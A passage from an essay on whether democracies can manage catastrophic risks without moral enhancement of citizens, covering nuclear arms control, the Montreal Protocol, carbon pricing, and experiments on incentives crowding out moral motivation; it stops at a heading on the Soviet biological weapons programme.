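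*Elite-public gaps in attitudes to nuclear weapons* (Smetana and Onderco, 2022), the pair's second paper on the subject, reports gaps between politicians and citizens on several questions, including nuclear use. Despite these gaps, politicians and citizens in Germany both reject nuclear use. Without any programme to make its people kinder, Germany reached this position through defeat, occupation and decades on the front line of the Cold War.

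Opinions about deterrence have proved less stable and have changed with circumstances. In the two years after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the share of Germans who thought the American bombs helped deter attacks rose from just under 40 to around 60 per cent, according to War on the Rocks. Attitudes then began to drift back.

### South Korea's popular bomb

Most South Koreans favour building their own nuclear weapons, but their government declines to do so. In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a research centre in Seoul, 76 per cent supported the idea, up from about 56 per cent in 2010. For a 2024 report, Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington surveyed South Korean officials, legislators, scholars and business people. Only 34 per cent were in favour, 53 per cent were against, and the rest were unsure.

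In January 2023 South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol said that his country might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. Three months later he signed a declaration with President Biden that reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, South Korea got regular consultations on American nuclear planning and visits by American missile submarines. Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, said in Washington in August 2025 that South Korea would keep to the treaty.

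An obvious explanation for the experts' reluctance is that L is very large for South Korea, which depends on exports, imported reactor fuel and an American alliance. People answering a short poll question may not think of sanctions. In surveys by the Korea Institute for National Unification, support fell sharply when the questions spelled out such consequences. The gap between the public and the experts may therefore reflect differences in information more than differences in values.

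For now, a small group in South Korea is holding to nuclear restraint against the wishes of a large majority. That might not last, since a presidential candidate could campaign on building the bomb, and experts who oppose it because of the alliance would have good reason to reconsider if the Americans left. South Korea's restraint therefore depends partly on decisions in Washington, over which South Korean voters have no say.

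### Fallout and the freeze

In other cases the public wanted more restraint than its leaders did. Fallout from the Castle Bravo test of 1954 turned nuclear testing into a public issue, and millions of Japanese signed petitions. In St Louis, scientists collected children's milk teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests that the body absorbs like calcium. The chemist Linus Pauling gathered signatures from thousands of scientists, and in November 1961 tens of thousands of American women stopped work for a day to protest. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

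The historian Lawrence Wittner, whose three-volume *The Struggle Against the Bomb* covers anti-nuclear movements around the world, believes that governments showed restraint largely because protest made it politically damaging not to. The test ban provides some good evidence for his view. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found the main American campaign against testing, carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and then helped Kennedy win support for the treaty at home.

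In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues that protest helped push American administrations into arms control talks. Protest could do this by threatening their chances at the next election, by giving critics in Congress a cause, or by strengthening officials who already wanted to negotiate. This narrower claim is easier to accept than the idea that protesters determined what the treaties said.

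There are other explanations for the test ban. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had badly frightened both leaders, and both hoped that a ban would make it harder for other countries to develop the bomb. Leaders also influenced the public, since Kennedy campaigned hard for the treaty and support for it rose over the summer of 1963. The protesters got only part of what they wanted, because the superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before, while the movement shrank. Many parents had been worried about what was in their children's milk, which is a good reason to protest but does not require concern for strangers.

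The freeze movement of the 1980s began when Randall Forsberg, an arms researcher, proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Up to a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and that autumn voters approved the freeze in eight of the nine states that held a referendum on it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate did not. President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in 1984. Three years later he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

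Wittner and Knopf partly credit the movement for Reagan's turn towards negotiation. Sceptics can point to Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and needed to cut military spending, and to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. Some of Reagan's supporters argue instead that Moscow gave way because NATO had deployed new missiles in Europe in 1983 despite enormous demonstrations. These explanations are compatible.

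West Germany provides some further evidence of the protesters' influence. Onderco and Smetana write that conservative politicians there could not ignore their own voters' fear of nuclear war, and some came to resent short-range missiles that would have exploded on German soil. The protesters failed to stop the missiles deployed in 1983, but they seem to have changed what conservative politicians were willing to defend.

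These campaigns do not fit neatly on either side of the wider dispute, because they mobilised very large numbers of people to change the decisions of a few, and drew much of their strength from fear rather than growing altruism. They also worked best when people were paying attention. Chatham House makes the general point that the level of public concern affects how much pressure politicians feel. That concern has been hard to sustain. Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf argue, in the study behind Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on public support for arms control*, that most people know little about arms control treaties and take their cue from politicians and experts. If so, leaders can usually find public support for a treaty they want, and may face little opposition if they do not want one.

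### After New START

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the two governments had already used.

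They could still have kept to the limits informally. Moscow proposed this, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026). Washington said it wanted a better agreement that also included China, which has far fewer warheads than either of them. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

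Six months later, in August, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and Russia saw no point in new initiatives. DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that no nuclear arms control treaty between the two countries remained in force at the end of September, when the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time.

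In November, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to Blinova (2026) in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's article *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*. Reagan and Gorbachev said the same in 1985 and followed it with a treaty and inspectors. The statement alone limits no weapons, and no government can check whether the others mean it.

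Small groups of people set these limits and later let them lapse, with no protest like the march of 1982 to make them hesitate. A more moral public might not have saved the treaty. Russians have little means of removing a government that refuses to negotiate, and even a kind person could want to include China, as the Americans did, for strategic reasons. A more attentive public might have done more, at least in the United States.

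Such agreements are also easier to end than to make. New START ended without a vote in either country, but a new treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate.

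## Can leaders act on costly risks without a change in public values?

Nuclear arms control requires little sacrifice from ordinary voters. A treaty that removes warheads would hardly affect their daily lives and may even save them money. Persson and Savulescu argue that a democracy cannot adopt measures that make people pay, such as fuel taxes, until the majority becomes more altruistic. Testing their claim therefore requires cases where the danger was expensive to remove.

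A leader might need one of three things from the public, and only the first requires new values. The first is moral conversion, in which people come to care more about strangers and future generations and accept sacrifices for their sake. The second is consent to a particular burden, which people may give out of self-interest, because they trust the government, or because everyone else has to bear it too. The third is inattention, which may be enough if people don't notice the burden or don't mind it enough to vote against anybody.

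### A handful of chemical companies

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs were drifting into the upper atmosphere and destroying ozone, which protects life from most of the sun's ultraviolet light. A thinner ozone layer would mean more skin cancer and eye disease, and probably poorer harvests.

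The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, at first required only a 50 per cent cut in CFC production, according to the US agency NOAA. In 1990 governments agreed to end production altogether, by 2000 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones, and in 1992 they brought the date forward. Almost every country has ratified the treaty. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) put the fall in emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals at more than 95 per cent.

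Billions of people benefited from CFCs, but very few companies made them. *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* (Seidel, Ye and Andersen, 2015) counts 22 countries with CFC plants in 1986, with plants in developed countries making about 95 per cent of the total. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) counts fewer than half a dozen major producers. The largest, the American company DuPont, had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity in the mid-1970s.

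DuPont spent a decade resisting regulation and then changed sides in 1986. Its own scientists had calculated that growing production would damage the ozone layer, and British researchers had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica the year before. But Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company also expected to make money. CFCs had become a commodity with thin profits. The substitutes were harder to make, so DuPont would face fewer competitors and could charge several times as much. Customers would never pay those prices while they could still buy CFCs. So DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs before it could sell the substitutes.

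The switch split the industry. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, writes that DuPont single-handedly destroyed the companies' united front. France's Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations, then grudgingly accepted it. Within months of the signing, thirteen producers were jointly testing whether substitutes were poisonous or harmful to the environment, while competing fiercely to bring them to market.

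The Montreal Protocol used trade rules to draw in countries that might have preferred to stay outside. Members restricted CFC trade with non-members and threatened to ban imports from them of goods made with CFCs. Suppose a country saves $20 million by continuing to use CFCs but loses $1 million in trade for every country that has joined the treaty. Once the treaty has more than 20 members, the country does better to join, whatever its people think about the ozone layer.

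### Did the companies already have the answer?

Some believe the treaty succeeded because the companies had substitutes ready. If so, its success would be little evidence that governments can impose a cost before anyone knows how to meet it. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, Dugoua (2023) tested this explanation by counting how often patents and scientific articles mentioned 14 possible substitutes. She compared these counts with those for other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with ozone.

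After 1987, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400 per cent and articles by about 500 per cent relative to the comparison group. Another statistical method gave smaller increases of 135 and 180 per cent. The rise took two or three years to show clearly and then continued. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they would have patented them at once. Chemists had known of the molecules for decades, but they did not know how poisonous the substances were, how to make them cheaply in bulk or how to adapt machines to them.

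The cost was also lower than companies had predicted. Early forecasts put the price of the main new refrigerant, HFC-134a, at three to eight times that of CFCs. By 2015 it cost about $7 a kilogram, Seidel and colleagues report, roughly double the old CFC price after adjusting for inflation. A household refrigerator holds perhaps 150 grams, so the new refrigerant added less than a dollar to its cost. Manufacturers also had to redesign compressors and other parts, but they could spread that cost over years. Most buyers never had to decide whether they cared enough about the ozone layer to pay more to protect it.

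Developing countries objected to the cost of phasing out CFCs and argued that rich countries had caused the damage to the ozone layer. Rich countries set up a fund to help them pay. The fund approved $150 million to close CFC production in China and $82 million to close it in India, amounts based on what the factory owners would lose.

Sunstein thinks the American government behaved throughout like a self-interested person. Its analysts expected the health benefits to Americans to exceed the costs by so much that the United States would gain from the required cuts even if no other country made them. The analysts did use a low discount rate, which gave a lot of weight to harm in the distant future and suggests some concern for people not yet born. But those people were future Americans, and a few officials chose the rate without asking the electorate to become less selfish.

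### What the aerosol boycott contributed

The public did play a part in the 1970s. After the first warnings, American shoppers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other manufacturers followed. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978.

The boycott was hardly a moral conversion, since shoppers had reason to fear skin cancer themselves, and pump sprays and roll-on deodorants worked well enough. It also led to little published research on replacements for the harder uses, such as refrigeration. Dugoua finds few patents or articles on the 14 substitutes before 1987. After the treaty, patents on substitutes that never went into consumer products rose about as fast as patents on the rest, so pressure from shoppers is unlikely to explain the increase.

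Still, the boycott mattered indirectly. It left American factories with too much capacity, and Maxwell and Briscoe show that this held CFC prices flat in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont therefore had less to lose when it abandoned the business. According to Falkner, the controversy also prompted DuPont to spend about $70 million researching substitutes in the late 1970s. The company identified several candidates but judged them all too toxic or too expensive at the time, and it stopped funding the research in the early 1980s. It is hard to say whether DuPont would have changed sides in 1986 if its CFC business had still been thriving.

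### The return of CFC-11

In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam, had risen even though a worldwide ban on producing it had been in force since 2010. According to Science News' *A drop in CFC emissions puts the hole in the ozone layer*, researchers traced about half of the illegal emissions to eastern China.

In 2018, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted companies that used CFC-11, and many said they preferred it because it was cheaper (EIA, 2021). The Montreal Protocol had worked largely by making compliance profitable, so it was vulnerable wherever small firms could still save money by cheating.

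After the scientific reports and the EIA's investigation, the Chinese government cracked down on producers (Inside Climate News, *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise*). Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the average for 2008 to 2012. Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the fall. In *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021) conclude that the world seems to have avoided any substantial delay in the recovery of the ozone layer. They also estimate that foam and other products in eastern China may contain up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013, much of which will eventually leak.

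Monitoring stations detected the gas, and a government with power over the factories acted, without anyone having to improve the foam makers' morals. But the monitoring network did not cover much of the world, and researchers never fully explained the emissions from outside eastern China. The treaty's members have since begun to extend the measurements to more regions. The outcome also depended on a very small number of scientists and investigators who cared enough to look.

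### Taxes that drivers can see

Climate policy is harder, because fossil fuels are in almost everything people buy and no small group of companies can replace them within ten years. Sunstein contrasts the Senate's unanimous approval of the Montreal Protocol with its 95–0 vote against the kind of climate treaty that governments negotiated at Kyoto in 1997. Prominent studies had suggested that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States far more than the country would gain, and presidents of both parties faced the same calculation.

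Carbon charges make the cost of climate policy visible. In November 2018, nearly 300,000 people in yellow vests blocked roads across France to protest a fuel tax rise that would have added about 6.5 cents to a litre of diesel. The government dropped the increase within three weeks, and the carbon tax was still at its 2018 rate in 2025. In Canada, the consumer carbon charge had reached 80 Canadian dollars a tonne by 2024, and the Conservative opposition campaigned to "axe the tax". Mark Carney, a Liberal who had long supported carbon pricing, became prime minister in March 2025 and cut the charge to zero from 1 April, shortly before winning an election.

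In these cases voters refused a modest cost and politicians gave way, but this only partly supports Persson and Savulescu, because many voters seem to have misjudged the cost. The Canadian government was returning about 90 per cent of the money to the public, and the parliamentary budget officer calculated that most households got back more than they paid, counting only the charge and the rebates. Many people did not know this or did not believe it. When the economists Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre asked French people about a similar scheme after the protests, most rejected it, and respondents tended to overestimate how much they would lose. A more altruistic public might have accepted the charge anyway, as might a better-informed or more trusting one, out of self-interest.

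Voters also respond to how a government divides the costs. In June 2021 the Swiss narrowly rejected a climate law that would have raised charges on petrol and air tickets. Two years later, 59 per cent voted for a law that set a target of net-zero emissions by 2050 and offered subsidies for new heating systems and cleaner factories. Swiss values can hardly have changed much in that time. The second law left out the unpopular charges, so voters were accepting an easier package that achieved less by itself.

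Charges that voters do not see tend to last longer. Canada kept its carbon price for large industrial plants when it abolished the consumer charge. The European Union has made power stations and factories pay for their emissions since 2005, and by 2024 those emissions had roughly halved. Companies pass some of the cost on in their prices, but it does not appear as a separate tax at the petrol pump or on heating bills. The EU planned to extend the system to petrol and home heating, but governments grew nervous and agreed in 2025 to postpone the extension by a year, to 2028.

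### How much sacrifice is left?

Public resistance depends on how much a policy demands. Crooked Timber's *Is there a democratic path to civilizational survival?* (2022) considers the proposal that rich countries should cut consumption to about the Latin American average, and says it would be surprising if a majority in North America or Western Europe voted for that, even if it were necessary. If safety required such a cut, Persson and Savulescu would probably be right that only a moral transformation could produce a democratic majority for it.

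In 2012 their doubts about clean technology rested partly on an estimate that even a 90 per cent cut in emissions per unit of economic output by 2050 would fall far short of what was needed. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year for forty years becomes a little over three times as large, so that cut would reduce total emissions by only about two-thirds.

Clean technology has become much cheaper since then. The International Renewable Energy Agency calculated that the average cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2024. It also found that 91 per cent of the renewable capacity completed in 2024 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. Electric cars made up about a quarter of new cars sold worldwide in 2025. Many buyers no longer sacrifice anything by choosing the cleaner option, or they pay slightly more at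 first and recover the difference through lower running costs.

Democratic Audit's *The tyranny of the short-term* (2015) says that a vast majority of Norwegians opposed a climate plan that would have cost them about as much as a rise in income tax from 36 to 37 per cent. According to the paper, most voters preferred to spend the money on things like weekend shopping trips to London. Yet in 2025 about 96 per cent of new cars sold in Norway were electric, because the government had for years made them cheaper by exempting them from the heavy taxes on other cars. The exemptions cost taxpayers billions of kroner in lost state revenue, but voters never had to vote for a separate climate tax. Norway could also afford this more easily than most countries because it sells so much oil and gas.

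Cheaper technology has not removed all need for sacrifice. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record of about 38 billion tonnes in 2025. Clean steel, cement and long-distance flights still cost more than conventional versions, and closing a coal mine hurts a town with no other large employer, even with subsidies. So Persson and Savulescu were right that technology alone would not be enough, but they overestimated how much voters would have to give up before the technology could spread.

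### What people say they would pay

People may also be more willing to pay than politicians assume. In 2021 and 2022 the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 others in their country they thought would do so. The poll covered about 1,000 randomly selected people in most of these countries, which together produce 96 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

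Sixty-nine per cent of respondents said they would give 1 per cent, and another 6 per cent said they would give less. More than half would give 1 per cent in 114 of the 125 countries, although the share was lower in the richest fifth of countries (62 per cent) than in the poorest fifth (78 per cent). Eighty-nine per cent wanted their government to do more. On average, respondents guessed that only 43 per cent of their fellow citizens would give 1 per cent, 26 percentage points too few, and the average guess was too low in every country.

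If these answers are sincere, most people already have the motives needed to accept a modest climate tax. The answers would also contradict Bostrom's guess that half of humanity would take a harmful action to save less than 1 per cent of a year's income. People who expected others to contribute were more likely to say they would contribute themselves, so the misjudgement could be lowering support. Telling the public how many others are willing would be much easier than making people more altruistic.

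But people could say yes to the interviewer without having to pay anything. The question did not specify a tax or who would collect the money, and the question about government action did not mention any cost. In countries where Gallup used the telephone, typically only about 9 per cent of the people it tried to reach took part, and those who agree to a long interview may be more public-spirited than those who hang up. In a separate American survey, people who said they would give 1 per cent donated 43 per cent more to a climate charity than those who said they would not. The answers therefore help identify who cares more, but they do not show that 69 per cent would vote for a charge.

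The 43 per cent estimate may then be less mistaken than it looks. People see how their neighbours drive, fly and vote, and may have guessed what those neighbours would actually do. If the 69 per cent figure overstates how many people are willing, part of the gap between the two figures comes from exaggeration rather than misplaced pessimism.

The 2015 survey that critics of moral enhancement relied on had a similar weakness. It found that 78 per cent of people in 40 countries wanted their government to sign a treaty limiting emissions, but did not ask what they would give up. The Paris climate agreement, which governments adopted later that year, let each country set its own target.

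CSSN's *Would you be willing to reduce your standard of living* describes research by Malcolm Fairbrother and colleagues, who found that people were more willing to accept sacrifices for future generations if they trusted politicians. People who expected living standards to rise were also more willing, which is odd if the sacrifice is seen as help for the needy. These findings are correlations, but they suggest that a government might win consent by keeping its promises and visibly spending money as it said it would.

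### Do governments follow opinion?

Even sincere public support would achieve little if governments ignored it. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared the outcomes of 1,779 proposed changes in American policy between 1981 and 2002 with the wishes of average citizens, richer citizens and organised interest groups. After accounting for the other groups, they found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no effect. Even when about 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, it happened only 43 per cent of the time.

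Critics replied that middle-class and rich Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes shape policy. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in the same data that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 per cent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent. On this reading, the middle class often gets what it wants, but partly because the rich want it too.

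Under either interpretation, improving the average voter's values may not be enough to protect the climate. If Gilens and Page are right, better-motivated citizens would still have to overcome organised interests. If their critics are right, the change in values would have to reach both the middle class and the rich, or at least not divide them.

Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2020) avoided the problem of overlapping preferences by running an experiment on members of Israel's parliament. They described a military crisis to the politicians and randomly varied the information they gave about public opinion. The politicians were more willing to use force when the public supported it, and thought that defying the public would hurt them politically. In other experiments, Israeli and American voters cared about parties' and candidates' security policies as much as their economic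 ones, so public opinion can also affect who takes office. The crisis was imaginary, and politicians may respond more to opinion about a war than about the rules for refrigerants, but the experiment is good evidence that leaders consider public opinion when they expect voters to be paying attention.

Voters usually pay little attention, which can help or hinder leaders who want to act on a risk. Few people followed the later ozone negotiations closely enough to object that refrigerators would cost slightly more. But earlier, in 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency had proposed limits on CFCs in uses other than aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe report that public interest had faded so much by then that the industry hardly needed its new lobbying group to block them. The limits came only after the ozone hole frightened people again.

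## Can rules and incentives work without widely shared morality?

China's crackdown on CFC-11 worked without changing the foam makers' values. Three eighteenth-century writers thought a whole state could work roughly this way, with laws that lead selfish people to behave well. All three relied on some means of enforcement that is much harder to provide between governments than within one country.

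### Devils, knaves and ambitious men

Immanuel Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), claimed that even a nation of devils could set up a working state if they were intelligent. Each devil wants laws that protect him from the others but would secretly like to exempt himself. A good constitution sets these selfish wishes against one another, so that the devils behave like good citizens in public even though their intentions are still bad.

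Kant's argument holds only if somebody can punish a devil who breaks the law. The devils must also want to survive, since that is why they accept laws. The argument therefore doesn't cover the would-be destroyers in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

Half a century earlier, Hume's *Of the Independency of Parliament* endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a government should assume that every man is a knave who cares only about his private interest. Hume thought this was "false in fact", because most people are fairly honest in private life, but he accepted the maxim because people behave worse in groups. Honour restrains a man acting alone, whereas a party member can count on his party's approval for whatever serves it and soon learns to ignore its opponents. Because assemblies decide by majority vote, a selfish majority also makes the whole assembly act as though it had no honest members.

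Yet Hume's main example depends on some honest people. The House of Commons controlled the money and could have taken over the entire government. According to Hume, it held back because the crown gave jobs to many members, who voted with the crown alongside "the honest and disinterested part of the house". If those jobs had secured 40 per cent of the votes, for instance, the crown would have needed just over 10 per cent more, from members voting on principle, to win a majority.

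In *The Federalist 51* (1788), James Madison wanted the officers of each branch of the American government to have the power to block the other branches and personal reasons to use it. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A president who vetoes a bill to protect his own position may also protect the public, even if he doesn't care about the public. Madison said this arrangement made up for "the defect of better motives", but he still called dependence on the people the primary control on government. In the same year he told Virginia's ratifying convention that it was "a chimerical idea" to expect any form of government to secure liberty without virtue in the people, because he was counting on voters to choose reasonably decent representatives.

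### Enforcement between states

Kant saw that his argument about devils applies only within a state. States, he wrote, "do not stand under a common external power", and he knew of none that had ever given up its plans because a legal scholar told it to. In theory the remedy was a world republic, but states did not want one, so he settled for a league that could not compel its members and admitted that war might break out again at any time. He also thought that enemies could make peace only if they kept some confidence in each other's character even during the war, which devils could hardly do.

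Madison's checks are also hard to reproduce between states. Congress and the president remain parts of the same government even when they obstruct each other for years, but a state can leave a treaty, as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Rival governments that try to check each other's power may also end up in an arms race.

Governments can still enforce some agreements by threatening to stop complying if the other side cheats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states each gain 3 a year while both keep a treaty. A secret cheater gains 5 a year until the other finds out. The treaty then collapses and each gets 1 a year. Over 20 years, keeping the treaty is worth 60. Cheating for n years before discovery is worth:

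5n + (20 − n) = 4n + 20

This is more than 60 when n is greater than ten, so two entirely selfish governments would keep the treaty if they expected to catch each other within ten years, and break it otherwise.

Fast detection can partly substitute for a world police force. Satellites can spot new missile silos fairly quickly. But a vaccine plant can look much like one that makes germ weapons, so discovery may depend on the people who work inside.

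### A fine in Haifa

Critics of Hume's maxim think it can do harm even where enforcement is possible. In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997), the Swiss economist Bruno Frey argued that laws which treat citizens as cheats risk destroying the goodwill that made most of them behave, an effect economists call crowding out.

The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week experiment in 1998 at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centres then announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late, and dropped it without explanation after 12 weeks. The other four centres had no fine at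 any point in the study.

| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Parents arrived late twice as often under the fine, and lateness stayed high after it ended. In *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, the economist Samuel Bowles (2008) suggests that parents had felt obliged not to inconvenience the teachers, and that the fine led them to think of lateness as something they could buy.

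Gneezy and Rustichini prefer an explanation in which nobody's morals need to change. The parents' contract did not mention lateness, so they did not know what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might even have expelled their child. The fine gave them reason to think that 10 shekels was the worst penalty, and they still thought so after it ended. The experiment cannot settle which explanation is right. If Gneezy and Rustichini's is, treaties could have the same problem, because a government that fears an unknown reaction may be more careful than one that knows it faces a brief trade ban.

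The fine was also small, at less than 1 per cent of the monthly fee and less than a babysitter earned in an hour. Gneezy and Rustichini say that a very large fine would probably have stopped parents from coming late.

### When incentives backfire

A fine for the same offence had the opposite effect in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late pick-ups at the town's 32 children's centres fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the town introduced penalties. Parents had helped design the scheme, and the town justified it by explaining the trouble lateness caused staff. The penalty rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. There was no control group, so something else may have contributed to the fall. The study also can't separate the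 effect of the consultation from that of the tougher penalties.

Talking to the people concerned seems to matter in other settings too. Bowles describes a game that Juan Camilo Cárdenas and his colleagues played with villagers in rural Colombia who lived off a nearby forest. Each player chose how much to take from an imaginary forest, and the group did best if everyone took little. In the first eight rounds, players took an amount about midway between the selfish choice and the best one for the group. Some groups could then talk before choosing, though they could not make binding promises, and they took less. Other groups faced inspections and modest fines. At first they took close to the best amount for the group, but by the last three rounds their choices were almost entirely selfish. The fined groups gave up only a fifth as much income to protect the forest as the groups that talked.

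Officials can react in the same way. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, quote Thomas Schelling's recollection of working in the White House in the early 1950s, when staff willingly came in for Saturday meetings because they felt their work was important. After the president ordered overtime pay for Saturdays, the meetings "virtually disappeared". This is only an anecdote, and whoever had to fund the overtime may have cancelled the meetings. But Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also survey fifty experiments, in which incentives often weakened moral motives and occasionally strengthened them.

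Incentives can reduce cooperation even after they end. In one experiment that Bowles cites, people who had played under an effective incentive scheme contributed 26 per cent less after it ended than people who had never been under it. *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024) also finds that cooperation between employers and workers in laboratory games could suffer after incentives were removed, mainly because employers offered lower wages. Workers responded to generosity much as before, so their characters had probably not changed.

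Larger studies outside the laboratory have been more reassuring. Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023), in *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, followed 5,019 Swedes, some of whom had been randomly offered about $24 to get a first Covid vaccination. The offer raised uptake by 4 percentage points. People who received it were no less likely to get a second dose without payment or to feel a moral duty to be vaccinated. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, combined experiments with 2,894 farmers and other users of natural resources. On average, conservation did not suffer once payments stopped, although they warn that real programmes may not produce the same results as the experiments.

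Some groups may react worse than average to incentives. In *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation*, Huynh, Jacinto and Huynh (2025) questioned 513 American adults who were hesitant about Covid vaccines. One in seven were willing to be vaccinated without payment but declined when asked to consider being paid. In an experiment on donations, Lancker et al. (2025) found the strongest crowding out among the more generous donors. This is a concern for any system that depends on a few unusually conscientious people.

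Bohnet and Frey, with Steffen Huck, found that people kept their contracts more often under strong or weak enforcement than under moderate enforcement. When enforcement is weak, people are careful about whom they deal with, so being trustworthy is an advantage. When it is moderate, they take more risks, but the penalties are still too light to deter cheating. Many arms treaties probably fall in this middle range.

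Frey's best evidence is *Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001), which compared tax evasion in Swiss cantons that differ in how much citizens decide by direct vote. In the most democratic third of cantons, the share of income that people hid was 7.7 percentage points below the average, after allowing for audits, fines and other differences. People may pay more willingly when they have helped to make the rules, but cantons with public-spirited citizens may also have been more likely to adopt direct democracy. By contrast, *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011) found that even in Denmark, a country known for trust, much of the honesty about taxes depended on reporting by others. Danes hardly ever evaded tax on income that employers or banks reported to the authorities, but often hid income that only they could report.

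Plutonium still needs to be guarded despite the risk of crowding out, because locks work even on people who resent them. Crowding out is a more serious danger where enforcers cannot observe what people do, for example when a scientist decides whether to mention a colleague's odd experiment. A laboratory that treats its staff as suspects may lose that kind of help.

### Dice and corruption

If rules worked equally well however honest people were, private honesty would have little to do with how well a country was run. Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz tested for a connection in *Intrinsic honesty and the prevalence of rule violations across societies* (2016). They asked 2,568 young people in 23 countries, mostly students, to roll a die twice in private and report the first roll. A report of one to five earned that many units of money, and a six earned nothing. Nobody else could see the die,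 so the researchers could not identify individual liars, but they could compare average reports. Honest reports would average 2.5 units, reporting the better of the two rolls would average about 3.5, and always claiming a five would earn 5.

Gächter and Schulz compared the results with an index of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud in each country. Participants claimed about 3.2 units on average in the countries with less rule-breaking and about 3.5 in those with more. Even there, most people did not lie as much as they could have. Many seem to have exaggerated only as much as they could partly justify to themselves.

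The index measured corruption in 2003, when most of the participants were children, so their own dishonesty cannot have caused it. Gächter and Schulz suggest that growing up among people who break rules makes a person less honest. If so, the study supports Powell and Buchanan's view that better institutions can improve people's morals.

But the dates do not rule out that dishonesty caused the corruption. Adults who took bribes in 2003 may have passed on to their children the attitudes that made them corrupt. Poverty or a history of bad government could also have caused both the corruption and the lying. Students also do not represent their countries, especially where few people go to university.

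The difference between the two groups of countries was also small, about a third of a unit on a scale from 0 to 5. Corruption differs greatly between, for example, Sweden and Tanzania, which were both in the study. The two scales are not directly comparable, but such a small difference in private honesty seems unlikely to explain most of the difference in how these countries work.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

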